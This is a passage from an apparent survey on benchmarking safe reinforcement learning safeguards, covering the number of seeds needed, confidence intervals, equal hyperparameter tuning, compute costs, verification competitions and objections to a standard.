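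*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for post-training, reports a standard deviation of about 0.05 between seeds. With that much variation, detecting a difference of 0.05 takes 16 seeds, a difference of 0.03 takes 44, and a difference of 0.02 takes about 99. If the quadrotor returns varied as much, ten seeds could reliably detect only differences of about 0.06 or more. For TD3, that would be enough to distinguish masking from projection, where the difference was 0.09, but not from random replacement, where it was 0.03.

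The formula assumes that results are roughly normally distributed, and rare failures break this assumption. Patterson and colleagues describe a task in which about 5 percent of DQN runs did very badly. Ten runs have a 60 percent chance of including none of these, and a 95 percent chance of including at least one requires 59 runs. They conclude that five runs are almost never enough for strong claims and that even 30 can be too few.

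*CRAX* (2026), a fast benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, trained each baseline with 20 seeds on eight tasks. The half-width of the 95 percent interval fell from about 90 percent of the mean with two seeds to 40 percent with three and 22 percent with five. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first few runs happened to agree. A minimum of 30 seeds therefore seems reasonable for the final comparison. Researchers can add more when results are close if they decide in advance on the rule for doing so.

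Researchers should use the number of trained agents as the sample size, not the number of test episodes. Repeated episodes with one agent show how consistently that agent performs, but not whether another training run would produce an equally good one. Researchers can also use the same seeds for every method, as *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) did for its variants. Each method then faces the same starting states and disturbances, and researchers average the differences between matching runs. This reduces noise if matching runs tend to do well or badly together.

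*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends reporting intervals instead of single averages. Its stratified bootstrap resamples each task's runs with replacement, recalculates the overall score and repeats this many times. The middle 95 percent of these scores forms the interval. On a benchmark of 26 games, the method worked well with ten runs per game, but its intervals were too narrow with three. A safety suite with six tasks would have far fewer scores to combine, so it would probably need more runs per task.

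For the overall score, Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. It is less sensitive to outliers than the ordinary mean and more precise than the median. Patterson and colleagues warn that it can hide catastrophic runs. A guaranteed safeguard prevents such runs from being unsafe, but the robot can still fail at its task, for example by never moving. Researchers should therefore plot every run, or at least report the worst ones.

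A standard evaluation should report results for each learning algorithm alongside overall scores. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* cites Krasowski and colleagues' benchmark as finding that replacement performed best, but doesn't mention that this was an average over five algorithms on stabilisation tasks. A table with one row per algorithm would make that limit harder to overlook.

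### Equal tuning

Settings unrelated to safety can change how methods rank. In *CRAX*, three safe learning methods earned rewards between 25 and 34 on one task when PPO's clipping parameter was 0.3. Lowering it to 0.1 raised their rewards to about 81, which put them ahead of a competitor. A standard evaluation would therefore need to tune every method equally thoroughly.

Patterson and colleagues describe a two-stage procedure in which researchers try many settings with a few seeds, then evaluate only the best setting with new seeds. *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026) tuned every method with four seeds and reported results from ten new ones. *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used 200 trials per tuning run and also kept separate seeds for tuning and evaluation. The new seeds remove the advantage of a setting that was merely lucky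 in the first stage. Researchers still can't tell whether the first stage missed a better setting, so Patterson and colleagues suggest repeating the whole procedure if there is enough computing time.

It seems fairest to give each category of provably safe methods the same tuning budget for each algorithm. An equal budget per configuration would favour replacement, which has more configurations than masking. With a budget per category, trying more penalties or learning tuples leaves fewer trials for the learning rate.

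### What it would cost

Testing the safety function at three levels of conservatism would increase the runs per task in Krasowski and colleagues' benchmark from 600 to 1,800. The 50 runs without a safeguard don't depend on the safety function, so they wouldn't need repeating, and the total would fall to 1,700. Using 30 seeds instead of ten would raise that to 5,100 runs, or about a billion training steps on the quadrotor.

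Choosing the configurations first would make the final stage much smaller. If one configuration per category remained for each algorithm, three categories, five algorithms, three levels of conservatism and 30 seeds would take 1,350 runs, plus 150 without a safeguard. Tuning at a single level of conservatism would add 4,800 runs, with 60 trials of four seeds for each algorithm in each category and without a safeguard, bringing the total to 6,300. Tuning at only one level saves computation but might favour methods that do best at that level.

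The generator mask needed 0.7 hours per run on the seeker task of Stolz and colleagues. At that rate, 6,300 runs take about 4,400 hours, or about three days on a machine that handles 64 runs at once. But the distributional mask would have needed 60 hours per run on the walker, so even 90 runs (30 seeds at three levels) would take 5,400 hours for one algorithm.

### Lessons from verification competitions

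Researchers in formal verification already hold regular competitions on related problems. ARCH-COMP compares tools for continuous systems and for hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete switches. VNN-COMP compares tools that prove properties of neural networks.

VNN-COMP uses common file formats for networks and properties, so every tool receives the same problem. Its scoring penalises a wrong answer much more heavily than it rewards a correct one, which discourages teams from claiming proofs they don't have. An evaluation of safeguards could adopt both practices by using a shared format for the task package and disqualifying methods that give a false guarantee.

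ARCH-COMP, billed as a friendly competition, groups problems by type, with separate categories for linear systems, nonlinear systems and the search for violations, among others. Safeguards would benefit from similar groups, because a method for four discrete actions hardly competes with one for six continuous motor torques. ARCH-COMP also encourages teams to submit software that others can rerun. This would be even more important for learned agents, because a verifier normally gives the same answer each time it runs, while a learning algorithm can produce a good agent with one seed and a poor one with another.

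### Objections to a standard

What counts as safe depends on the application, so no set of tasks can represent all uses. Results from a drone that must stay above a yard are little help to a power company that must keep voltage within limits. This is a good reason not to publish a single overall ranking, but evaluations can still share measures, which a power company could apply to its own task.

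Researchers might also tailor their methods to the benchmark. If every quadrotor task had a box-shaped verified set centred on zero, the simplest continuous mask would look excellent. Organisers could keep some variants with different masses, obstacles and disturbance bounds secret until teams have submitted their software. The verifier would have to accept these as inputs, which would also show how much manual work each new system takes.

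A standard could also settle the terms of comparison too early. A suite from 2023 might have made the centred box its official continuous mask, a year before better masks appeared. Numbered versions and open submission of new methods would reduce this risk, although researchers would then need to rerun older methods.

The conflict between making tasks difficult and measuring results exactly is harder to resolve. Yuan and colleagues cite advice that benchmark problems should be complex enough to reveal a controller's weaknesses but simple enough to compare easily. Researchers have asked for larger systems, but they can compute the best safe return and the full set of safe actions only for small ones. A suite probably needs both small tasks with exact measures and large tasks with lower bounds.

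Finally, a leaderboard could encourage researchers to pursue small gains over understanding. Patterson and colleagues argue that experiments should explain how algorithms behave rather than pick winners. The evaluation could also require too much computation for small research groups. Organisers could reduce this burden by publishing all training runs and the precomputed safety functions. A group with a new projection method could then train only its own agents and compare them with the stored results.
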